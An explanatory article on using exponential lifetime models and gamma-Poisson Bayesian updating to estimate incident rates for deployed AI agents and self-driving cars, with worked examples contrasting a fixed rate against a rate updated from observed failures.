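# Exponential lifetime models and Bayesian updating of incident rates for deployed AI systems

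## Failure rates, exposure and the exponential model

An exponential lifetime model is a probability model of how long something runs before it fails. Its one assumption is that the risk of failing in the next hour, or the next mile, is the same however long the thing has already run. Engineers have long applied it to electronic parts, and analysts now apply it to self-driving cars, chatbots and AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by calling software tools). Bayesian updating is a method for revising an estimate as evidence comes in. Here, analysts use a system's record of failures and failure-free use to revise their estimate of how often it fails.

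The exponential model works well with Bayesian updating if the failure rate is treated as uncertain. If the rate is fixed in advance, no number of failures can change the forecast. People often confuse uncertainty about the rate with the separate question of whether a constant rate suits an AI system at all.

### Failure and exposure

Measuring how often an AI system fails requires a definition of failure. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves that definition to the reliability engineer and the customer. Failure is harder to define for an AI system than for a light bulb. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) want the definition to cover conduct as well as output, including unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. They would even count a correct answer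 as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and count it as a success when an agent notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. Someone who cares only about final answers would score the same log differently. A failure is therefore an event that counts against the system under a stated definition, and a failure rate means little without that definition. An incident is a failure in real use that causes or nearly causes harm.

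Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. Calendar time is often a poor unit. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests measuring exposure in miles for a self-driving car and in number of calls for an algorithm inside a larger product. For agents, task-hours or tool calls are the obvious candidates. The failure rate, λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure.

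A failure rate is a count of failures divided by exposure, such as miles driven, and ranking systems by rate can reverse their ranking by count. Pan and colleagues reanalysed records of disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, for self-driving cars tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per thousand miles compared with 0.083 for Waymo.

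### From a constant hazard to the exponential curve

A failure rate describes a stretch of use, while the hazard describes a single moment. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next small interval, given no failure so far, divided by the length of that interval. NIST compares it to a car's speedometer, which may show 45 mph now and a different speed a second later. The hazard counts only units that are still working, since units that have already failed cannot fail again. If S(t) is the probability of reaching exposure t without a failure, and f(t) is the probability density of the time of failure, the hazard is h(t) = f(t)/S(t).

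Now let the hazard be the same number λ at every t. To get through t plus a tiny further amount dt, the system has to survive to t and then survive dt, which it does with probability 1 − λdt:

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − λdt)

Subtracting S(t) from both sides and dividing by dt gives dS/dt = −λS. The survival probability shrinks in proportion to itself, as a radioactive sample does. Since S(0) = 1, the solution is

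S(t) = exp(−λt)

The exponential model assumes a constant failure rate, or hazard, λ. The mean time to failure is 1/λ and the median is about 0.693/λ. NIST's handbook page *Exponential* notes that no other lifetime distribution has a constant failure rate, so assuming a constant hazard is equivalent to assuming exponential lifetimes.

The model is also memoryless. Given that a system has already survived s, its chance of surviving a further t is S(s + t)/S(s) = exp(−λ(s + t))/exp(−λs) = exp(−λt), which does not depend on how much the system has already been used.

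If an assistant fails at a constant rate of 0.01 per task-hour, or once per hundred task-hours on average, the chance that it fails at least once in its first hundred hours is 63.2%. Its chance of getting through the next ten hours without a failure is 90.48%, whether it is new or has already run for fifty hours without one. *Exponential distribution for reliability analysis*, by the reliability-software vendor HBK, uses the same figures to show that preventive replacement does not improve reliability when the failure rate is constant, since the chance of reaching sixty hours without a failure is 54.88% whether or not the unit is replaced with a new one at fifty hours.

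Most AI systems go back to work after a failure. If the same constant hazard applies after each restart, and the waiting times between failures are independent, the failures form a homogeneous Poisson process. The number of failures N in exposure t then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(N = k) = exp(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

Setting k = 0 recovers the survival probability. The assistant above averages one failure per hundred task-hours. Over that period, the chance of no failures is 36.8%, of exactly one also 36.8%, of exactly two 18.4%, and of three or more 8.0%. Three failures in a hundred task-hours would therefore be unusual, but would not prove that anything has changed.

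Exposure from different units can be added together. The National Academies (the US scientific advisory body) explain that if every unit on test has the same exponential lifetime distribution, the total number of failures is Poisson with mean λT, where λ is the failure rate and T is the total time on test across all units. A hundred copies running for an hour therefore give as much information about the failure rate as one copy running for a hundred hours. This is very convenient for anyone with a large fleet and little time, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the hazard does not change with how long each copy has been running.

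### Why engineers adopted the model

The exponential model is appealing partly because it has only one parameter, the failure rate. Estimating it requires just the number of failures and the total exposure, which is useful when nobody has recorded anything else.

Component rates also add. If a machine stops when either of two independent parts with constant failure rates λ₁ and λ₂ fails, its survival probability is exp(−λ₁t) × exp(−λ₂t), which equals exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t). The machine's lifetime is therefore also exponential, with a rate equal to the sum of the parts' rates. MIL-HDBK-217, the US military's handbook for predicting the reliability of electronics, turned this into a procedure in which engineers look up a rate for each type of component and add up the rates.

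A deeper justification for the exponential model comes from combining many sources of failure. Collins and Huzurbazar, in *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*, a 2014 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, grant that the exponential is a bad model for most types of component, because parts wear out. Yet in a large system of such parts, the times between failures can still be almost exponential. Telephone engineers had relied on the same effect decades earlier. An exchange serves thousands of subscribers, each of whom calls rarely and in a personal pattern, but the combined stream of calls looks Poisson. Palm published the first proof in 1943, Khintchine gave a more rigorous one, and Drenick made the case for complex equipment in 1960. Intuitively, when each source contributes very rarely, two successive failures almost always come from different sources, so the pattern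 of any one source doesn't show in the combined stream.

Drenick's version requires the components to be independent, with none contributing more than a negligible share of the total. It also requires immediate repair or replacement, and a system that has run long enough to reach a steady state. In simulations, Collins and Huzurbazar found that ten components were enough when all the lifetimes came from the flexible gamma family, but that a mixture of families needed more. The steady state may be the harder condition to meet. *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems*, a US defence report, argues that in many cases equipment does not last long enough to reach it.

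Engineers also appeal to the "bathtub curve", on which failures are frequent at first, level off for a long useful life, and rise again with wear. NIST recommends the exponential model for the flat middle. *Ensuring AI’s trustworthiness*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, applies the whole curve to AI, with early failures from flaws in design and training data, then a useful life with random failures, then decline as the world moves away from the training data. The post gives examples but no failure counts, and one example fits badly. It classifies the 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving car struck a pedestrian, as a random failure, while explaining that the system had no training for jaywalkers. Such a gap is a persistent defect, and only the timing of encounters with jaywalkers is random.

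### What a constant rate requires of an AI system

That example suggests a better account of where an AI system's failure rate comes from. A given version of the system handles most situations but is liable to fail in some. Those situations arise more or less at random during use, and λ reflects how often they arise and how likely the system is to fail in them. On this account, λ stays constant and the Poisson formula holds if the system does not change, the situations it meets do not change in kind or frequency, and failures do not cause one another. All three conditions are hard to meet in deployment.

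The exponential model assumes an unchanged system, but developers replace the AI model, rewrite its instructions and give it new tools. Pan and colleagues argue that the affected parts need retesting after any such change, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer be valid. They propose treating retraining and policy changes as repairs and comparing failures before and after. Agents with lasting memory are harder to handle, because what they store can change their behaviour between official versions. An old, partial remedy is to use a series of constant rates, week by week or month by month, which NIST notes can approximate any changing rate. For AI systems, the natural division would be by version. Each rate is then estimated from less exposure, and models in which the rate varies smoothly with time exist partly to avoid this problem.

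A constant failure rate λ assumes unchanged conditions of use. For an AI system, those conditions include the training data. According to Hong and colleagues, an object missing from the training set lies outside the intended operating environment, even if the street, the weather and the car have not changed. Conditions also change when new users bring new requests or someone else updates an agent's tools. People who have seen a system do well on easy work will probably give it harder work, so λ can rise without any change to the software. Attackers are a worse case because they look for the situations in which the system fails, rather than encountering them at the ordinary frequency.

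The Poisson model assumes that failures are independent. That is reasonable for tyre wear across a thousand cars, but a thousand copies of one model share every blind spot, so a situation that makes one copy fail is likely to make the others fail around the same time. These failures have a common cause rather than causing one another, but they break the Poisson count just as direct causation would, and agents that pass messages to each other can add direct causation as well. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together. If two checkers each miss one error in a hundred, and their misses are independent, both miss the same error once in ten thousand cases; if they have identical blind spots, this happens once in a hundred. Failures then arrive in clusters, and the error bars on the estimated rate are far too narrow even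 if the rate is right on average.

This last condition also undercuts the argument from many small sources. A single quirk of the shared model can be active across a whole fleet at once, which makes it much harder to treat the fleet's failures as the pooled output of thousands of rare, unrelated quirks. That treatment may be reasonable for a single copy on varied work. No system meets the three conditions exactly, so the practical question is how long they hold well enough. They may well hold for a frozen version doing steady work for a few weeks, but they almost certainly do not hold for a product line over two years.

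### Two clocks

"Constant over time" is ambiguous for AI systems because exposure can be measured in two ways. The first is the total use of a whole fleet over months, such as millions of miles or thousands of task-hours. The second is progress through a single task, measured in minutes, steps or conversation turns, which restarts at zero with each task. A failure rate can be constant by one measure but not by the other.

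Suppose an agent's tasks all have ten steps, and it fails only at the tenth, with probability 10%. A company that runs a thousand such tasks a day will see about a hundred failures a day, which is a steady fleet rate of 0.01 per step. Within each task, however, the hazard is zero for nine steps and then jumps. The fleet rate gives nearly the right chance of success for a whole task, since ten steps at 1% each give 90.4% and the true figure is 90%. But halfway through a task, an exponential model with that rate puts the chance of success at about 95%, when it is still 90% because the risky step lies ahead. Conversely, an agent can run the same risk at every step of a task while each new release lowers that risk, so that the hazard is flat within tasks but the fleet rate falls from month to month.

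Reliability engineers already make a similar distinction. NIST reserves "hazard rate" for the first failure of items that nobody repairs, and uses "rate of occurrence of failures" for systems that people fix and return to service. A task that ends at its first failure resembles the unrepaired item, and a fleet that keeps running after failures resembles the repaired system. Evidence about one rate is therefore little help in estimating the other. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) of how long chatbots stay consistent when a user presses them over many turns. Abrupt shifts in the meaning of the conversation sharply raised the hazard of an inconsistent answer. This hazard is measured within a conversation, so the finding is compatible with any trend in the number of complaints per month.

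### A constant rate and a fixed rate

A constant rate stays the same over time, whether or not anyone knows its value. A fixed rate is one that a forecaster enters as a known number and never revises. Constancy is a claim about the system, while fixing the rate is a modeling decision, so a rate can be constant without being fixed, and vice versa.

The December 1965 revision of MIL-HDBK-217 gave a single constant rate of 0.4 failures per million hours for all monolithic integrated circuits (circuits made on one piece of silicon), according to the history in the National Academies' *Appendix D*. That rate was constant over time and also fixed, because an engineer's own chip failures did not change the published number. Later editions changed the method, but the engineer's failures still had no effect on the published rate. NIST introduces the exponential as a model with one *unknown* parameter,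 so the rate is constant but can be learned from data. A rate can also be fixed without being constant, as when a forecaster assumes that λ halves with every software release and never checks.

The exponential model is memoryless, so an assistant's past does not affect its future failures, but its record is still evidence about its failure rate λ. If λ is known to be 0.01 per hour, the assistant has a 90.48% chance of surviving the next ten hours, even after fifty hours without a failure. If λ is unknown, fifty failure-free hours are some evidence that it is lower than 0.01, and five failures in those hours would be strong evidence that it is higher.

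A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of λ chosen before looking at the data. For example, the analyst might think one failure per hundred task-hours most likely, but give some probability to one in twenty and one in a thousand. When data arrive, each value gains or loses probability depending on how probable the data are under that value, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. A month with many failures shifts probability towards higher rates, and a long run without failures shifts it towards lower ones. In the gamma-Poisson model, this update takes only two additions. Treating the rate as fixed is equivalent to using a prior with all its probability on one value, which no data can change because every other value has zero probability.

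## Why a fixed rate cannot learn from failures: a worked example

Two assessors, Anna and Ben, are forecasting failures for the same hypothetical fleet of AI agents. The fleet meets every condition of the exponential model: its software and work don't change, and failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ. Neither assessor can observe λ directly. Anna fixes it at 1 failure per 100,000 task-hours. Ben's best guess is the same number, but he allows that it could be wrong.

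The agents then fail three times in 50,000 task-hours. At Anna's rate, the expected number of failures over that time is 0.5, and the chance of three or more is about 1.4%. This may surprise her, but her forecast for the next 50,000 hours depends only on λ and the number of hours. She still puts the chance of no failures at exp(−0.5), or 61%, as she did before the fleet started work, and she would do the same after thirty failures.

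### Ben's arithmetic

Ben chooses a gamma distribution as his prior. This is a flexible curve over positive numbers with two parameters, a and b. Its height at λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. Ben sets a = 2 and b = 200,000 hours, for a mean of 1 failure per 100,000 hours. He can think of this as having already seen two failures in 200,000 hours. The prior is fairly loose, with 90% of its probability between one failure in 560,000 hours and one in 42,000.

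The Poisson probability of k failures in t hours is proportional to λ^k × exp(−λt). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability:

λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ) × λ^k exp(−λt) = λ^(a+k−1) exp(−(b+t)λ)

The result is another gamma curve, with a + k in place of a and b + t in place of b, so an update in the gamma-Poisson model takes only two additions. Ben's posterior has parameters 2 + 3 = 5 and 200,000 + 50,000 = 250,000. Its mean is 2 failures per 100,000 hours, double the prior mean. His probability that the true rate is above 1 per 100,000 hours rises from 41% to 89%.

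The new mean is the average of the prior mean (1 per 100,000 hours) and the observed rate (6 per 100,000 hours), weighted by the hours each is based on. Ben gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 per 100,000 hours.

To forecast, Ben averages the survival probability exp(−λt) over all the values of λ that he considers possible. With a gamma distribution the integral has a simple answer:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ exp(−λt) × [b^a λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ) / Γ(a)] dλ = (b / (b + t))^a

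Here Γ(a) is the constant that makes the area under the gamma curve equal to one. This survival curve belongs to the Lomax distribution, a form of the Pareto. With a = 5 and b = 250,000, Ben's chance of no failures in the next 50,000 hours is (250/300)^5, or about 40%.

| Record over the first 50,000 hours | Anna's chance of no failure in the next 50,000 | Ben's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet started | 61% | 64% |
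| No failures | 61% | 69% |
| One failure | 61% | 58% |
| Three failures | 61% | 40% |
| Six failures | 61% | 23% |

Ben's initial survival probability is slightly higher than Anna's, even though their mean rates are equal. Survival probability falls steeply at first as λ rises and then flattens out, so the low rates in his prior raise the average by more than the high rates reduce it.

This doesn't prove that Ben is right. Before the fleet started, he gave three or more failures only a 2.7% chance, so they surprised him too. If the true rate is 1 per 100,000 and the fleet was unlucky, Anna's 61% is correct and Ben's 40% is too pessimistic. Ben will correct that mistake as hours without failures accumulate, but if the true rate is 6 per 100,000, Anna's estimate will stay wrong because her rate is fixed.

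Ben's method is long-established and standard. The *Handbook of Bayesian reliability estimation methods* sets out the gamma prior for exponential data and illustrates it with failures of nuclear reactor components. *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data* (Harman, 2017), a guide for US defence testers, expresses the same update in terms of the mean time between failures. Ben can also update after t hours without a failure, by adding zero to a and t to b, as he does in the second row of the table. This works because the chance of no failures in t hours is exactly exp(−λt), so Harman's warning that the simple formula breaks down when a test ends without any failures does not apply to Ben's update.

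### Why past failures cancel

Anna's forecast does not depend on the particular numbers in the example. Suppose the fleet's waiting times between failures are t₁, t₂, … , tₙ. If Anna knows λ, the waiting times are independent, and their joint probability density is a product with one factor for each:

f(t₁, … , tₙ | λ) = λexp(−λt₁) × … × λexp(−λtₙ)

Her forecast for the next waiting time, given the record, is the density of all n + 1 times divided by the density of the first n. Every factor that involves the record appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the whole record cancels:

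f(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, … , tₙ, λ) = λexp(−λtₙ₊₁)

The argument requires independence and a fully specified distribution, but not an exponential shape. The same cancellation occurs if a forecaster takes it as known that λ halves with every release, because observed failures cannot change even a more elaborate curve if its parameters are all fixed.

Bayes' rule leads to the same place. Anna's prior gives probability 1 to one rate, λ₀, so the posterior probability of λ₀ is

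P(λ₀ | data) = P(data | λ₀) × 1 / [P(data | λ₀) × 1] = 1

The 1.4% appears in both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction, so it cancels, no matter how much better a rate of 6 per 100,000 would have fit the three failures.

Ben's joint density looks different, because he has to average the product over λ:

f(t₁, … , tₙ) = [b^a × Γ(a + n) / Γ(a)] / (b + t₁ + … + tₙ)^(a+n)

This expression does not split into a separate factor for each waiting time, since all of them appear inside the same bracket. One short waiting time therefore makes Ben expect other short ones. The agents have not influenced each other, but Ben has learned something about the rate they share.

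### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Ben's joint density for the waiting times depends only on their number and sum, so their order does not matter. Statisticians call such observations exchangeable. Independent observations from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable observations need not be independent. Littlewood and Wright (1995) make this point in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment* about software that succeeds or fails on each demand. Averaging over an unknown failure probability leaves the outcomes exchangeable but no longer independent.

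The idea goes back to Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), which held that a probability is one person's degree of belief. This makes an "unknown failure rate" hard to interpret, since people do not usually need experiments to discover their own beliefs. Gillies explains in *The subjective theory* that de Finetti introduced exchangeability to deal with probabilities that look objective, such as those of a well-balanced die. An assessor who judges that the order of observable events carries no information can derive the unknown rate from that judgement.

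De Finetti's theorem provides the derivation. For events with two outcomes, Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, explains that anyone whose beliefs about an infinite sequence are exchangeable is reasoning as if someone had picked a coin of unknown bias and then tossed it independently. Coen, Gutiérrez and Mena (2019), in *Modeling Failures Times with Dependent Renewal Type Models via Exchangeability*, write the theorem for failure times. In their version, one draws a lifetime distribution F from a prior over distributions, then draws every lifetime independently from F. Anna's model is the classical model of independent lifetimes, which they note is the special case in which the prior puts all its weight on a single F.

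To treat exchangeable lifetimes as independent, an assessor has to claim complete knowledge of their distribution. The theorem therefore suggests that independence is a strong assumption, though it can look like the cautious one when we know nothing about how failures are related. Ben also assumed that F is exponential, which doesn't follow from the theorem and could be wrong.

*Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis* (Singpurwalla, Arnold and colleagues, 2017) considers two components with the same unknown chance θ of surviving a mission. The assessor has no idea what θ is and gives it a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Given θ, both components survive with probability θ², so the chance that both survive is the average of θ² over the prior, which is 1/3. Each component's own survival chance is 1/2, and multiplying the two gives 1/4. That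 answer requires two separate unknowns, θ₁ and θ₂, and an assessor who believes that learning one would reveal nothing about the other.

The difference between 1/3 and 1/4 is 1/12, which is the variance of θ. If the assessor knew that θ was 1/2, the variance would be zero and the chance that both components survive would be 1/4. When θ is uncertain, the assessor learns from seeing one component survive, and the chance that the other survives rises from 1/2 to (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. With θ fixed at 1/2, that chance doesn't change.

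The shared uncertainty raises the chance that both components survive, which helps a system that needs both. It also raises the chance that both fail from 1/4 to 1/3, so a system that needs only one of them survives with probability 2/3 rather than 3/4. An operator who uses one agent as a backup for another will be too optimistic if they multiply the failure probabilities as if they were independent.

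Lifetimes can also share an unknown that lies outside the components. Lindley and Singpurwalla (1986), in *Multivariate distributions for the life lengths of components of a system*, objected to the usual assumption that parts of a system fail independently, because a harsh environment tends to make all of them fail early. In their model, the environment multiplies every part's failure rate by the same unknown factor. *On the reliability function of a system of components* (1988) describes this as a model for systems whose working environment differs from the test bench. An AI agent is in a similar position when it moves from evaluation to real customers. If the customers are harder to handle than the test, every copy of the agent will fail more often, so the first few failures are evidence about the failure rate of every copy.

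With a gamma distribution for the unknown factor, the algebra is the same as Ben's. The letter *On a generalization of a model by Lindley and Singpurwalla* gives the correlation between two lifetimes in this model as 1/a when a is greater than 2; otherwise the variances are infinite and the correlation does not exist. Ben's a is 5 after the three failures, so the correlation between the next two waiting times is 0.2. At a = 200 it would be 0.005, and he would learn almost nothing from any one waiting time.

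### A falling hazard in a system that does not improve

Ben's predictive survival curve has a feature that looks like a mistake. Its hazard, which is the rate at which (b/(b + t))^a shrinks in proportion to itself, is

h(t) = a / (b + t)

This rate falls as t grows. With Ben's original prior, it starts at 1 per 100,000 hours, drops to 0.8 after 50,000 failure-free hours, and reaches 0.5 after 200,000. Yet Ben assumes throughout that the fleet's underlying failure rate never changes.

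The hazard falls because Ben's knowledge changes, while the agents' reliability stays the same. If the fleet runs for 200,000 hours without a failure, high values of λ become hard to believe, so his average estimate of λ falls. When a failure does occur, the hazard jumps. If the first failure comes at 10,000 hours, Ben's estimate will have fallen from 1.00 to 0.95 per 100,000 hours, and it then rises to 1.43, even though the agents have not become less reliable.

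Barlow (1985), in *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, showed that any prior on an exponential failure rate λ leads to a decreasing predictive hazard. The predictive hazard at time t is the mean of λ given survival to t, and its derivative is minus the variance of λ given survival to t. A variance cannot be negative, so the hazard cannot rise. It stays level only if the variance is zero, which means that the assessor has fixed the rate.

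Rodrigues and Wechsler (1993), in *A discrete Bayes explanation of a failure-rate paradox*, gave a simpler version for systems that operate in separate runs. The chance of failure is unknown but the same on every run, and it has a uniform prior. The predicted chance of failure is 1/2 on the first run, 1/3 on the second if the first succeeded, 1/4 on the third if both succeeded, and so on.

A falling hazard can also reflect real differences between units. Proschan, in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, studied air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet airplanes. The pooled data seemed to show a decreasing failure rate, but each airplane had exponential failures at its own rate. The formula for this mixture is the same as Ben's, except that the spread of rates is actual variation across airplanes rather than Ben's uncertainty about a single rate. More data would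 shrink Ben's spread but confirm the one Proschan found.

So a falling curve is poor evidence of improvement unless we know what produced it. Coen and colleagues show that a process with a constant but unknown rate can have exactly the same correlations between failure counts at different times as a Poisson process whose rate falls. The expected counts still differ, since they grow in proportion to time if the rate is constant and level off in the matching falling-rate process. But only a forecaster with several comparable fleets could see this difference clearly, and Ben has only one fleet.

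### How a strong prior nearly fixes the rate

A gamma prior does not guarantee that an assessor will learn much. Ben could keep his mean at 1 per 100,000 and make both parameters a hundred times larger, which would amount to claiming that he had seen 200 failures in 20 million hours. The table shows how three failures in 50,000 hours change different priors with this mean.

| Prior (a; b in hours) | Posterior mean per 100,000 hours | Chance of no failure in the next 50,000 |
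|---|---|---|
| 0.5; 50,000 | 3.50 | 24% |
| 2; 200,000 | 2.00 | 40% |
| 20; 2 million | 1.12 | 57% |
| 200; 20 million | 1.01 | 60% |
| Fixed rate | 1.00 | 61% |

With a = 200, Ben still updates his estimate, but by so little that he is in practice using a fixed rate, as Anna does. For any of these gamma priors, doubling the mean would take a + 1 failures in the 50,000 hours, which is three for the prior he actually used and 201 for the one with a = 200.

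The strong prior will eventually give way to the data, but this can take a long time. Suppose the true rate is 6 per 100,000. With a = 2, Ben's estimate should reach half the true rate after about 133,000 hours and eight failures, but with a = 200 it takes about 13 million hours and 800 failures, which is too long to wait if the failures are serious.

The prior also slows the update in Harman's worked example, though less severely. It is centred on a mean time between failures of about 69 hours and carries the weight of 47 failures. Ten failures simulated from a system with a true mean of 80 hours then average 95 hours apart, but the most probable value rises only from about 66 to 71 hours. Harman also repeats a reliability textbook's warnings against, among other things, overly narrow priors and zero values. Even a wide prior can prevent learning if it gives some rates zero probability.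 If Ben had spread his probability evenly over rates up to 2 per 100,000 and given none to higher rates, no number of failures could have raised his estimate above 2.

A very loose prior is also a problem, because a single early failure can then change the forecast drastically. Harman advises choosing the prior, and trying out alternatives, before collecting data. Otherwise an assessor can pick whichever prior gives the answer they wanted. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office, suggests basing the prior on earlier testing, provided that the testing resembles operational use. When the stakes are high and there is little evidence for a prior, assessors can also choose a conservative one, as some do for self-driving cars.

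### The case for fixing a rate

A long record is one good reason to do what Anna does. Gillies gives the example of a uranium isotope, whose chance of disintegrating within a year can be calculated from quantities in physics textbooks. If a laboratory counts three times as many decays as expected one afternoon, it should check the detector before revising the textbook values.

Ben can agree with that without changing his method. Suppose the rate of 1 per 100,000 hours came from 2,000 failures in 200 million hours. After the three new failures, his posterior mean would be 1.001 per 100,000 hours, and his forecast would match Anna's 61%. A long record justifies a strong prior, which behaves almost like a fixed rate. But the record has to describe the same kind of thing. That is true for uranium atoms, but the record of an AI agent built on a model released last month will mostly come from its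 predecessors.

Littlewood and Wright examined how much such predecessors can help. They treat each product's failure probability as a draw from a distribution that describes a family of similar products, where "similar" means only that the assessor has no reason to expect one product to be more reliable than another. Their numerical results suggest that even if no earlier product has ever failed, this record improves confidence in a new one only modestly, because the assessor doesn't know how much products in the family differ. Finding out would take data on many products, and developers tend to have plenty of data on only a few.

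Anna could instead have taken her rate from a requirement. Engineers need target rates to design against, and Littlewood and Wright mention one of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for the computers that fly some civil aircraft. A target is a decision about what the rate should be, so using it as a forecast assumes that the system meets it. Suppose a regulator requires at most 1 failure per 100,000 task-hours, and Anna uses that limit as her rate. She then cannot report a probability that the fleet is in breach, because she has assumed that it is exactly at the limit. Ben can update on the three failures and report a probability of 89%.

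Very low targets make this worse because they are hard to check by experience. Littlewood and Wright cite a result by Littlewood and Strigini that a system that has run for x hours without failure has only about a 50:50 chance of running for another x without failure. Ben's formula gives the same answer if he starts from a flat prior, with a = 1 and b = 0. After x failure-free hours, his forecast for the next x is (x/(x + x))^1, which is 1/2. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours this way, he would first need to observe a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years with a single machine.

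The last defence of a fixed rate is its simplicity, which has some merit. Anna can add the rates of independent components to get the rate of the whole system. Ben can add gamma distributions as easily only if they all have the same b, and otherwise he will probably need a simulation. In practice, the obstacle may just be access to software. Harman provides code in Matlab as well as in R, the free statistical language, because government testers may not have permission to install R. For a single fleet, though, Ben's method takes only two additions, so simplicity seems a poor reason to ignore three failures.

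### Re-estimating is not the same as updating

If a 1.4% event seems too unlikely to be chance, Anna can re-estimate λ. Many organisations that use fixed rates do something like this on a schedule, and it is much better than never revising the rate. But the learning happens outside her model, so she has to invent rules for when to revise, how much of the record to use, and how far to move the rate.

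If she recalculates from the last 50,000 hours alone, three failures give a rate of 6 per 100,000 hours, and her estimated chance of a failure-free next period drops from 61% to exp(−3), or 5%. If that next period has no failures, her estimated rate becomes zero and her estimated chance of another failure-free period becomes 100%. Both swings are unreasonably large. Ben's estimated chance would rise from 40% to 46% after the same failure-free period, because he keeps the earlier evidence and weights it by its hours.

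Anna does better if she pools all the data. If her original rate came from two failures in 200,000 hours, she now has five failures in 250,000, and her new estimate is 2 per 100,000 hours, the same as Ben's posterior mean. Her chance of no failures in the next 50,000 hours is 37%, close to his 40%. The forecasts differ more over longer periods. For the next 500,000 hours, Anna's chance of no failures is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, while Ben's is (250/750)^5, or about 1 in 240. Five failures are too few to establish that the rate is 2 per 100,000 hours, and Ben allows for the possibility that it is much lower or much higher. Both expect ten failures in those 500,000 hours, but the variance of the count is 10 for Anna and 30 for Ben, so Ben also gives a higher probability to counts far above ten.

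Ben also gets the same posterior whether he updates after every failure, every Friday, or once at the end, because additions can be done in any order. If Anna uses only recent data, her estimate depends on when each reporting period begins. Singpurwalla and colleagues stress that a forecast depends on both the length of the mission and the moment of assessment. The forecast for the same mission may change as information accumulates. Ben's model determines that change, whereas Anna has to decide on it separately.

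### What updating cannot repair

Ben's prior covers every constant failure rate, but it gives zero probability to λ changing over time. On that question he is in the same position as Anna, who also gave every alternative zero probability.

Suppose the fleet runs for a million hours at the original rate and fails ten times. Ben's posterior is then gamma(12; 1.2 million), with a mean of 1 failure per 100,000 hours. A new release raises the true rate to 6 per 100,000, and six failures follow in the next 100,000 hours. Ben updates to gamma(18; 1.3 million), with a mean of about 1.4 per 100,000, less than a quarter of the true rate. He applied his model correctly, but because it assumes a fixed rate, a posterior that was justified for the old version became an overconfident prior for the new one. One remedy is to discount old evidence, as some assessments of driverless cars do.

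Exchangeability has the same limitation. If the order of the failures carries no information, then three failures on the first day and three on the last day must lead to the same posterior. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses coin tosses to question whether real beliefs are exchangeable. Someone who sees heads and tails alternate perfectly will expect the pattern to continue, but will expect something else after a jumbled sequence with the same number of heads. Order matters to people who are unsure what kind of process they are watching. An operator who sees three failures on the last day will suspect that something has just broken, and has good reason to investigate.

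Dependence between failures causes a different error. If Ben's three failures all came from one faulty tool that three agents called, he has arguably counted one event three times. Counting it once gives a posterior of gamma(3; 250,000) and a 58% chance of a failure-free next period, compared with 40% if he counts it three times. Bayesian updating does not determine which count he should enter. Harman similarly warns that the results may be skewed when lifetimes are far from exponential, and that the analysis does not show how badly.

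Ben can enlarge the model by giving some prior probability to a rate that rises or falls, or by letting the shared environment change over time, as *Multivariate Life Distributions Induced by Gamma Process Environments* (Singpurwalla and Youngren, 1989) does for systems of components. Bayes' rule will then shift probability between these forms as it does between rates. But telling the forms apart takes more data than he has. Even if all three failures had come in the second half of the 50,000 hours, he could not rule out a constant rate, which would produce that pattern one time in eight.

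## Showing from test miles that a self-driving car rarely kills

Ben had three failures in 50,000 hours to learn from, but people who assess self-driving cars care most about deaths, which are so rare that a test fleet may never record one. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they do no worse. Google's 55 test cars had by then covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Cars that killed people at the human rate would have had a 98.6% chance of covering those miles without a death, so the lack of deaths was almost no evidence about whether Google's cars were any worse than human drivers.

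### Where the 275 million miles come from

Suppose that deaths arrive at a constant rate of λ per mile, so that the chance of none in t miles is exp(−λt). Kalra and Paddock wanted a test long enough that cars no better than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

exp(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × t) = 0.05

t = ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

"Driving to Safety" treats each mile as a separate trial with a small chance of a death, but at rates this low the exponential model gives the same answer. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is below the benchmark, a test with no deaths has to last about three times the average distance between deaths at the benchmark rate, because ln(20) is almost exactly 3. That is about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes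 uses for components, the same formula gives about 64 million miles.

This analysis assumes a constant rate, since every mile counts equally, but unlike Anna, it does not fix the car's λ. It tries to rule out a λ of 1.09 by calculating how surprising a clean record would be if λ were that high. Kalra and Paddock do fix the rate for human drivers, and acknowledge that this makes their distances too short. The human rate is itself an estimate and changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

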